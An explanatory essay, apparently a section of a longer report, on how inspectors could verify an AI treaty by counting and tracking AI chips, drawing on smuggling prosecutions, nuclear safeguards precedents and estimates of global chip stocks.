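The notice rule may be the most useful of these. It makes an empty rack a violation unless the technical body has already approved the move, so a state could not explain the rack afterwards with a shipping note that inspectors would have to authenticate. The draft weakens this by letting a state report emergency transfers as soon as practicable instead of 14 days ahead. A state that had secretly removed 1,000 chips could claim that a cooling failure had forced the move.

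The draft treaty's rules on broken chips would also stop a state from hiding working chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose 4 percent of a state's 100,000 chips fail each year, but it reports 5 percent. If inspectors accepted that figure without checking, 1,000 working chips would come off the list each year. Zhangzidao's managers similarly used dead scallops to explain the absence of stock that their boats had already harvested. Under the treaty, the state would have to produce every dead chip for supervised destruction. It also could not salvage parts without permission, because technicians might assemble working hardware from several broken units.

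The 120-day deadline is probably too optimistic for small sites. Under Scher and colleagues' own timetable, inspectors monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but may take up to two years for those between 16 and 100. An incomplete register on day 120 would not prove that a state was cheating. The words "where available" leave a more serious gap, because without an identifier for a chip, inspectors cannot tell whether they have already counted it elsewhere.

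### Keeping the count true between visits

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech system that needs no new inventions. Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count the chips and check that a random sample of the registered chips is present. If chips could leave between visits, the inspectors would also install cameras and control the perimeter. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaty and adds that inspectors would examine the chips for tampering.

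Monitoring a data center's exits can show whether chips have been removed, much as seals on an oil tank show whether oil has been, but the owner can keep using the chips. Inspectors have to know about every exit. They also have to open outgoing crates, because a large data center constantly sends out failed parts and packaging, and a chip is small enough to leave with either.

If a site's entrances and exits are monitored, inspectors can draw up a material balance. A site that held 10,000 chips in January, received 2,000, shipped 1,500 and destroyed 100 under supervision should hold 10,400 in April. Auditors make the same calculation when they work out year-end stock from a later count, but chip inspectors could watch each shipment themselves.

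The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is the Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a facility, which the IAEA uses to calculate a material balance. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that lists a data center's chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems.

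Krawec considered this idea sound but rated its feasibility low, because no central body has the power to demand such reports. That rating would change if states signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Chips should be easier to count than uranium. Much nuclear material comes as powder or liquid, so a small gap in the balance may be measurement error, but a gap of ten chips means that ten chips are missing or someone miscounted. Chips are harder to detect at a distance, because nuclear material gives off radiation, while a stolen AI chip, as Scher and Thiergart point out, looks much like any other computer part.

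Krawec also recommends copying the way the IAEA compares three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, such as trade data, news reports and information from other states. An auditor would call this corroboration, and it works only if the streams are independent. Wirecard's partners and trustee seemed to corroborate each other, but they weren't independent. So shipping records from the exporting country would help inspectors more than figures from the importing state's customs service.

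### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect a large diversion. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them are missing. As with invented lines in a stock list, the chance that *n* random checks find no missing chips is 0.99ⁿ, so 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent are missing, 59 checks are enough for the same chance.

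The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the inventory, so 299 would do almost as well for a million chips. It depends much more on the share of chips missing, as the table shows for an inventory of 100,000. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long the missing number of chips, if they were H100s, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run their treaty would allow.

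| Chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 | about 2 days |
| 1,000 | 299 | 12 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 117 days |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 2 years |

A sample of 299 chips would therefore probably reveal a diversion large enough to finish a forbidden training run within two weeks. A state that diverted only 100 chips could finish the run in four months, and the same sample would have about a 26 percent chance of catching it. Repeated visits would help, because each new sample could reveal that the chips are still missing.

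The arithmetic holds only if inspectors choose the entries themselves, at random, and the state doesn't learn the choice in time to move chips into place. Inspectors must also be able to reach every site on the register, and they must treat any empty slot as a finding rather than accept an excuse, as Satyam's auditors apparently did with letters from the banks.

The checks must also be independent, and checks on chips in the same server are not, because a smuggler would take the whole server. AI chips usually come in servers, often with eight chips in each, so an inspector could check 299 chips by opening only 38 servers. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, checking 38 gives only a 32 percent chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would have to visit about 299 different servers to get back to 95 percent.

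Substitution weakens the checks more than any of these problems. The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If the state replaces each missing chip with a replica and inspectors recognise only one replica in ten, 299 checks have a 26 percent chance of exposing a 1 percent diversion, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 checks. If inspectors can't recognise replicas at all, they could check all 100,000 declared chips and find nothing wrong.

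### Dummy servers in a warehouse

American prosecutors say that smugglers have already used replicas. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China, where American law forbids their export without a licence. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

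Super Micro's own staff checked where its servers went. When these staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers that looked right but did not work, and later reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, according to prosecutors, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

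*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the scheme also used false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-center space. When Super Micro's compliance staff stopped shipments, Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped the buyer control what auditors could see.

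Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026) to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. Sun's plea makes it very likely that servers were diverted, but it does not establish Liaw's role or every detail of the staging.

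If the allegations are right, the scheme would have passed the two simplest checks, counting boxes and comparing serial numbers with sales records. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the fraud.

The buyer's need for electricity was another clue. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 80,000 chips, and at 700 watts each they would draw 56 megawatts before cooling. This is a rough estimate because the servers held several kinds of chip, but running anything like that number would require a large power connection, which a warehouse doesn't have. The buyer could have replied that the servers were waiting for a data center, which would explain why someone allegedly forged leases. Inspectors of a declared inventory could limit this excuse by requiring states to install chips within a fixed time or store them under seal.

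### What other smuggling cases add

The Super Micro case is the most detailed of several. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in Florida in November 2025 over exports of Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) describes an alleged route from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a separate case, in which prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand.

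In all these cases, the alleged route, used or only planned, ran through a country where the seller could record an apparently lawful delivery. A treaty register would have the same weakness if inspectors stopped tracking a chip once a buyer had signed for it. This is why Scher and colleagues want the sending and receiving states to coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt of each international shipment.

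Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not previously acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

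Several senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, that Nvidia and the Justice Department were both investigating, and that some attempts to inspect shipments were refused. The lack of proof is weak evidence about shipments that could not be inspected. EY's forensic staff were in a similar position at Wirecard when management ended Project Ring.

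Huang's testimony is useful because Nvidia profits from selling chips and has little to gain by admitting that it loses track of some. But he gave no reliable total, and outside estimates are very uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range.

A chip can also serve a forbidden user without moving. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Inspectors at those sites would find every chip in its declared place. To detect such diversion, they would have to examine what the chips are running and for whom.

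These cases are imperfect evidence about treaties. The accused are private smugglers deceiving a government, whereas a government deceiving inspectors could close a road, instruct customs officers and jail an informant, and would have less need for an elaborate front company. The known cases are also only those that investigators uncovered, so smugglers more careful than Sun may have escaped detection.

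### Identifiers that are hard to move

A sticker with a serial number can be moved to another chip, so inspectors would do better with an identifier inside the chip. Some AI chips, including the H100, already have one in the form of a private key, a secret number that only one chip should hold.

The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its key to compute a signature from that number, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the maker recorded at the factory. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance or copy it from another chip. A dummy server could not answer, and two data centers could not both present the same chip at the same moment, which is in effect what De Angelis's workers did with oil when they pumped it between tanks.

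This check works only while the chip's signing key stays secret. If engineers extract the key, any computer can sign as that chip while the real chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states, which would have the chips in their own buildings and might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

The chipmaker is another weak point, because a state could order its own chip company to give two chips the same key or to keep copies of the keys. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states evaluate each other's chip designs and test finished chips for hidden flaws. That would be a major concession for any company that regards its designs as trade secrets.

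### Making the chips compute

An inspector who cannot rely on labels or keys can demand work that only real chips could finish by a deadline. This is a challenge test, like EY's demand that Wirecard transfer €440 million. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar check, in which inspectors re-run part of a data center's past work on trusted computers to confirm that its chips did what the operator recorded. That check is mainly meant to verify how a state used its chips rather than whether the chips are there.

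The inspectors could bring fresh random problems to a data center, such as pairs of very large tables of whole numbers to multiply. Multiplying two tables with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns each takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or roughly two seconds on an H100 at its rated speed.

Checking the answers takes much less computation. If a chip returns C as the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. The two always agree if C is correct, and they disagree at least half the time if it is wrong. Twenty repetitions leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong answer. Each repetition takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can handle, so inspectors would not need their own data center.

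The deadline determines how much a state could hide. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips, and the problems would take all of them, working together, 60 seconds. If the inspectors allow 70 seconds to cover normal delays, 8,572 chips could finish in time if they shared the work perfectly, so as many as 1,428 could be missing. A challenge test can therefore expose a warehouse of dummies, but random checks of individual chips are better for detecting the loss of a few percent.

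A state could also cheat by sending the problems to computers elsewhere. The most convenient would be the diverted chips, which could return answers over a cable from the secret site. Inspectors would have to disconnect the data center from outside networks during the test, or restrict the connection so tightly that the problems and answers could not pass through it. Inspectors should test all of a state's declared sites at the same time, so that one site cannot help another. They also need to know which models of chip are present, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

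Borrowed chips are easier to detect than borrowed money. An auditor can't tell Wirecard's own euros from euros it borrowed for the day, but inspectors can require each chip to sign its answer with its own key, which would expose borrowed chips unless someone had extracted the keys. The main drawback is that testing interrupts the chips' work. A one-minute test wastes little computing time, but cutting off a data center that serves hospitals or banks could do real harm. Operators would therefore need either spare capacity or some notice, and notice would give a cheating state time to bring chips back.

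### Locating a chip from a distance

Inspectors could visit less often if chips reported their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that times a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives four milliseconds after the message left, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could not get a reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, in under 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

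The weakness is again the private key. Someone who extracts it can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which will then answer on time while the chip is in Shanghai.

Even with a secure key, the method suits export controls better than treaties. Customs officials want to know whether a chip has left Singapore for China, and locating it to within several hundred kilometres may be enough for that. But a state breaking a treaty can keep its chips inside its own borders. If it moves 1,000 of them from a declared data center to a secret one 50 kilometres away, the response times may hardly change. States may find the method easier to accept because it reveals only a chip's general location, but inspectors would still need cameras and counts to establish that the chip is in the right building.

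Location checks are also not ready for this use. According to Scher and colleagues, current chips lack tracking software, and owners could refuse an update that added it. Scher and colleagues expect such updates to work mainly against individuals and companies, not states. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop. A faster option is to enclose existing chips with a small secure processor, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that these cases would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Technicians would first have to find the chips and get physical access to them, so the cases could not replace the initial inventory.

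In 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Such a law could make it harder to smuggle chips through third countries and give engineers experience with location checks. But it would not by itself give treaty inspectors a system they could trust. China would have little reason to accept location reports from American chips under an American law, and the United States would be just as suspicious of reports from Huawei chips.

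## Finding AI chips and data centers left out of a declaration

If a state declares 40 data centers, inspectors can visit all of them, find every declared chip, and still not know whether there is a 41st. They face the same problem as auditors looking for debts that a company such as Enron has left out of its accounts.

The IAEA distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the material a state has listed is there, in the stated amount and form. It is complete, as in an audit, if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting known sites, but to test completeness they have to search the whole country or work out from other evidence how much material the state should have.

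### A material balance for a whole country

The material balance that inspectors can draw up for a single data center also works for a whole country, once they add production and foreign trade:

*expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction*

Suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 200,000, imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 50,000 in front of inspectors. It should end the year with 1,400,000. If it declares only 1,330,000, inspectors know before searching any buildings that 70,000 chips need explaining.

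The opening stock is the hardest entry to check. If the state started with 1,050,000 chips and left 50,000 of them off its first declaration, it could honestly report everything afterwards and the balance would still add up every year. To catch this, inspectors have to start the calculation long before the treaty, ideally with the first AI chips anyone made, when the opening stock was zero.

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the expected stock of AI chips is the number ever made minus the number destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, give the figures needed for a rough estimate in *How to Catch a GPU*. They took the figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press.

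| | Million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 | 17% |
| In data centers that Epoch has located | about 3.0 | 15% |

The owners of 4.5 million chips are unnamed, and the addresses of 17 million are unknown. Most of the 17 million are unlocated because Epoch looked only for large data centers that had left public traces, not because anyone hid them.

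Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but the total almost certainly measures computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to an H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors count physical chips, so they would need a separate balance for each model. If they compared their count with a total in H100-equivalents, a warehouse with a million TPUv7s would seem to be 1.3 million chips short.

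The total is also old. It matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold up to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The total also includes chips that were sold but not yet in use. Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million of the 20 million were running, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a firm that builds servers. An inspectorate that compared sales with installed chips would therefore have found a gap of about 4 million even if nobody had hidden anything.

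Epoch records who owns chips, but verifying a treaty would require knowing which country each chip is in, and American companies own many data centers abroad.

### How much a small error can hide

An error of 1 percent in a total of 20.2 million would be 202,000, which could hide two clusters of 100,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, each cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

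Errors this large do occur. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from its estimate for other owners. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figures predate the correction, their figure of 3.36 million for other owners should be nearer 2.4 million. Two weeks later Epoch added an estimate of chips smuggled into China, which it had previously left out.

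Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in little more than a day. But a cluster that big would draw over a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, so a cheating state would more likely hide a tenth as many chips or fewer. A worldwide balance this rough could not reveal them.

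An inspectorate could do much better than Epoch, which has to infer sales from outside. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, and chips can be counted exactly. Inspectors could also check these figures against suppliers' figures. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If a chipmaker bought memory for 500,000 chips and reported making 400,000, it would have to explain the difference. These checks are weakest for chips made before the treaty, especially where the state controls both the chipmaker and its suppliers.

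Nuclear accounting shows how hard it is to reconstruct the past, even with good intentions. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014), by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the United States added up all the plutonium it had ever made or acquired and subtracted what it had used or lost. The result differed from its measured stock by 2.8 tonnes. After more work, the gap was still 2.4 tonnes in 2012, or 2.5 percent of the inventory. That is 300 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Most of the unaccounted-for plutonium is probably in waste, but nobody can say for certain.

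### North Korea and South Africa

In the early 1990s the IAEA had to judge the completeness of two nuclear declarations, with opposite results.

In its initial declaration in May 1992, North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the equipment. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, and separation removes that americium, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last separated the plutonium. The samples gave several dates, which suggested at least three operations between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

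The declared 90 grams were there, but North Korea had evidently made more. The samples could not show whether the extra amount was grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected, partly from American satellite pictures, that North Korea kept waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

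South Africa joined that treaty in July 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, without explaining why it had any. In March 1993 it admitted that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors had to find out whether the declared uranium was all the country had made. Most records of the warheads had been lost or destroyed.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, inspectors could not verify the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa declared with an ordinary material balance, because the enrichment plant had not measured its leftover depleted uranium carefully enough. But South Africa gave them shift-by-shift operating logs covering the plant's 15 years. It also let them visit every site they asked for, question staff and send samples of the records to a laboratory to be authenticated. The inspectors used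 the logs to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. The people doing the calculation did not know how much South Africa had declared, so they could not steer towards that answer. Their result was very close to the declared figure.

The logs were good evidence because the operators had kept them to deal with technical faults in the plant, long before anyone expected an inspection. Forging 15 years of consistent shift records would have been a huge task, at least without AI. Chip factories keep similar records of the silicon wafers they process and the share of chips that pass testing. States could preserve these records now, while there is no treaty and little reason to alter them.

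In North Korea, inspectors found that something was missing but could not follow it up without the state's cooperation. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other states to believe that, so it cooperated, and inspectors could test the whole history of the plant. A state with a secret data center would have strong reason to behave like North Korea, so inspectors cannot plan on getting the access they had in South Africa.

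Chip inspectors would also lack the kind of revealing samples that inspectors had in North Korea, because a declared chip carries no trace of undeclared ones. The nearest equivalent may be the AI models that a country produces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including testing models for unexplained gains in capability. If a developer's new model were far better than its declared chips could have produced, inspectors would have grounds to ask how it was trained. But the developer could attribute the gain to a better algorithm, and a state could keep the model secret.

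The IAEA changed its methods after these cases and after Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that the older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. States that accept a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, now declare more kinds of sites and make it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places. Baker knows of no major failure under the stricter system, which is encouraging, but some violations may not have been discovered.

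### Looking for the building

A material balance can show that chips are missing, but someone still has to find them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. A cluster this size usually needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which are visible in satellite images.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite pictures reliable for finding data centers above roughly 10 megawatts. They base this on a single open-source program by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above that size in its sample. It missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the threshold is a rough guide. Intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper pictures and more analysts, but the program was tested on data centers that nobody had tried to disguise.

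A state could disguise a 10,000-chip cluster quite simply, by putting it in a corner of a big factory. The servers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers would stand out on a small building. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a whole cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

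Electricity records can help find undeclared data centers because most buildings use less power at night, while a data center's use barely falls. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A cluster of about 100 H100s draws 100 kilowatts, too little to stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a state could bypass the company by building its own generator.

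Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and power records as independent, so one may reveal a site that the other misses. This is reasonable if the owner hasn't tried to hide the data center, but less convincing if the owner has deliberately disguised it. For example, if a cluster were inside an aluminium smelter, the smelter would explain both the building's appearance and its electricity use.

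Purchase records also cover chips at smaller sites, because those chips were bought from someone too. Epoch used such records to identify the owners of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as it could place in a particular building. But a buyer can resell chips or use a front company, as in the smuggling cases, and the last company in the records then no longer has them.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared chips by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and following payments. They would learn little from a data center's internet traffic, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. The IAEA cannot spy, so it relies on tips from member states, as it did in North Korea. Inspectors should investigate tips even from rival states, which may be as self-interested as the short-sellers who published reports on Wirecard.

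A treaty can make undeclared chips and data centers easier or harder to find. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Ten clauses in those treaties forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two parties, so a treaty with many members would have no precedent in the database for including them.

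Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally, because no state wants to make the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, and Scher notes that no one has ever used this power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The trigger would have to catch a disguised cluster without sending inspectors to every smelter.

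Employees know things that satellites can't detect, and they helped expose both Wirecard and Enron. Scher suggests secure reporting channels, large rewards, and asylum for a whistleblower's family. He cites the SEC's programme as a model for the rewards. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whether anyone reports a secret data center depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. With five, it is 10 percent. This assumes that people decide independently, but if the state jails the first person who talks, the others will probably keep quiet.

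### Data centers under the sea

Some people have suggested that a state could hide a data center on the seabed, where cold water would cool the chips. Microsoft tested a capsule with 864 servers 36 metres deep off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

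*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model in undeclared underwater data centers with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. It estimates that the state would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and cooling would be easier than on land.

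Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same fault rate per chip, training on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or replugging a cable, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. A state could instead install many spare chips and connections, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

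Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate how much they would warm the sea by dividing the heat they release by the heat that the passing water can absorb. For 200 megawatts, a cluster 100 metres wide, a warm layer 10 metres deep and a current of 0.17 metres per second, the calculation is:

*200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C*

Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes 4,000,000 joules. A thermal satellite would probably not detect the warming, because the sea surface varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees and most coastal currents are faster than the speed assumed here. In a calm lake, the water could warm by up to 2.4 degrees.

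Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. They would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

Inspectors would have a better chance during construction. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables this project would need. Inspectors can follow these ships using satellites and tracking signals. If the state laid the cables before the treaty, though, inspectors would have to watch for repair ships instead.

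Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed. This seems right, because technicians can walk into a factory without attracting attention. An inspectorate should probably spend a small part of its budget on seabed sites.

### When less computing power is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored data centers, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

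Inspectors can monitor known chips one at a time, and in the worst case they can cut the power to the building. New chips come from a handful of factories, which inspectors can watch or shut down. A lower limit makes both jobs more expensive but still possible. It is a bigger problem when inspectors search for undeclared chips, because buildings that house small clusters look ordinary and there are far more buildings to check.

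The table extends the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 to other sizes of cluster.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Signs outside, if undisguised | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 12 days | about 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 4 months | 12 days | about 1 day |
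| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 100 | Almost none | 33 years | 3 years | 4 months |

If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, a state needs about 10,000 chips to do it in four months, which is around the limit of what satellites can reliably find. If it takes 10²⁴ operations, a shipping container of chips is enough.

Recent news from the AI company Anthropic makes the lower figures more relevant. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that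 some had needed much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above a set number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed. Another sets it at 10²⁵, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴. The higher limits would be easier to enforce but would permit most of today's leading models, at least until a regulator refused them a licence. The lowest would forbid those models, but inspectors would have to find clusters that they can't recognise in satellite images.

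*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described Anthropic's figures as "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is compatible with a statement about "most" models. The reply is fair for now, but it should reassure inspectors only a little, because by Nesov's own rough estimate, newer methods could train a model that had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations with a third as many.

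A state also needs computing power for experiments before the final training run. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new ideas with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also notes that many improvements bring little benefit in small training runs. A secret project trying to overtake the leading developers would therefore probably need a much larger cluster than a project that copied published methods.

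If inspectors track every new chip, they have to search only for chips made before the treaty, and a hidden cluster can't replace the ones that break. But better algorithms can make old chips more useful faster than they wear out. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips loses 100 of them in two years. The remaining 900 can then do what 8,100 could have done at the start. Delaying the search therefore helps the cheating state, unless the treaty also slows research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

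Limits based on a model's abilities instead of its computing power would not solve this problem. Kaplan discusses one such measure, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. Inspectors could use it to test a declared model, but they can't test one they don't know exists.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that law, commerce or national sovereignty may cause enforcement to fail before technology does. A state that can veto inspections, as the United States and China apparently could under the draft treaty, might keep inspectors out of a building that satellites had already found.
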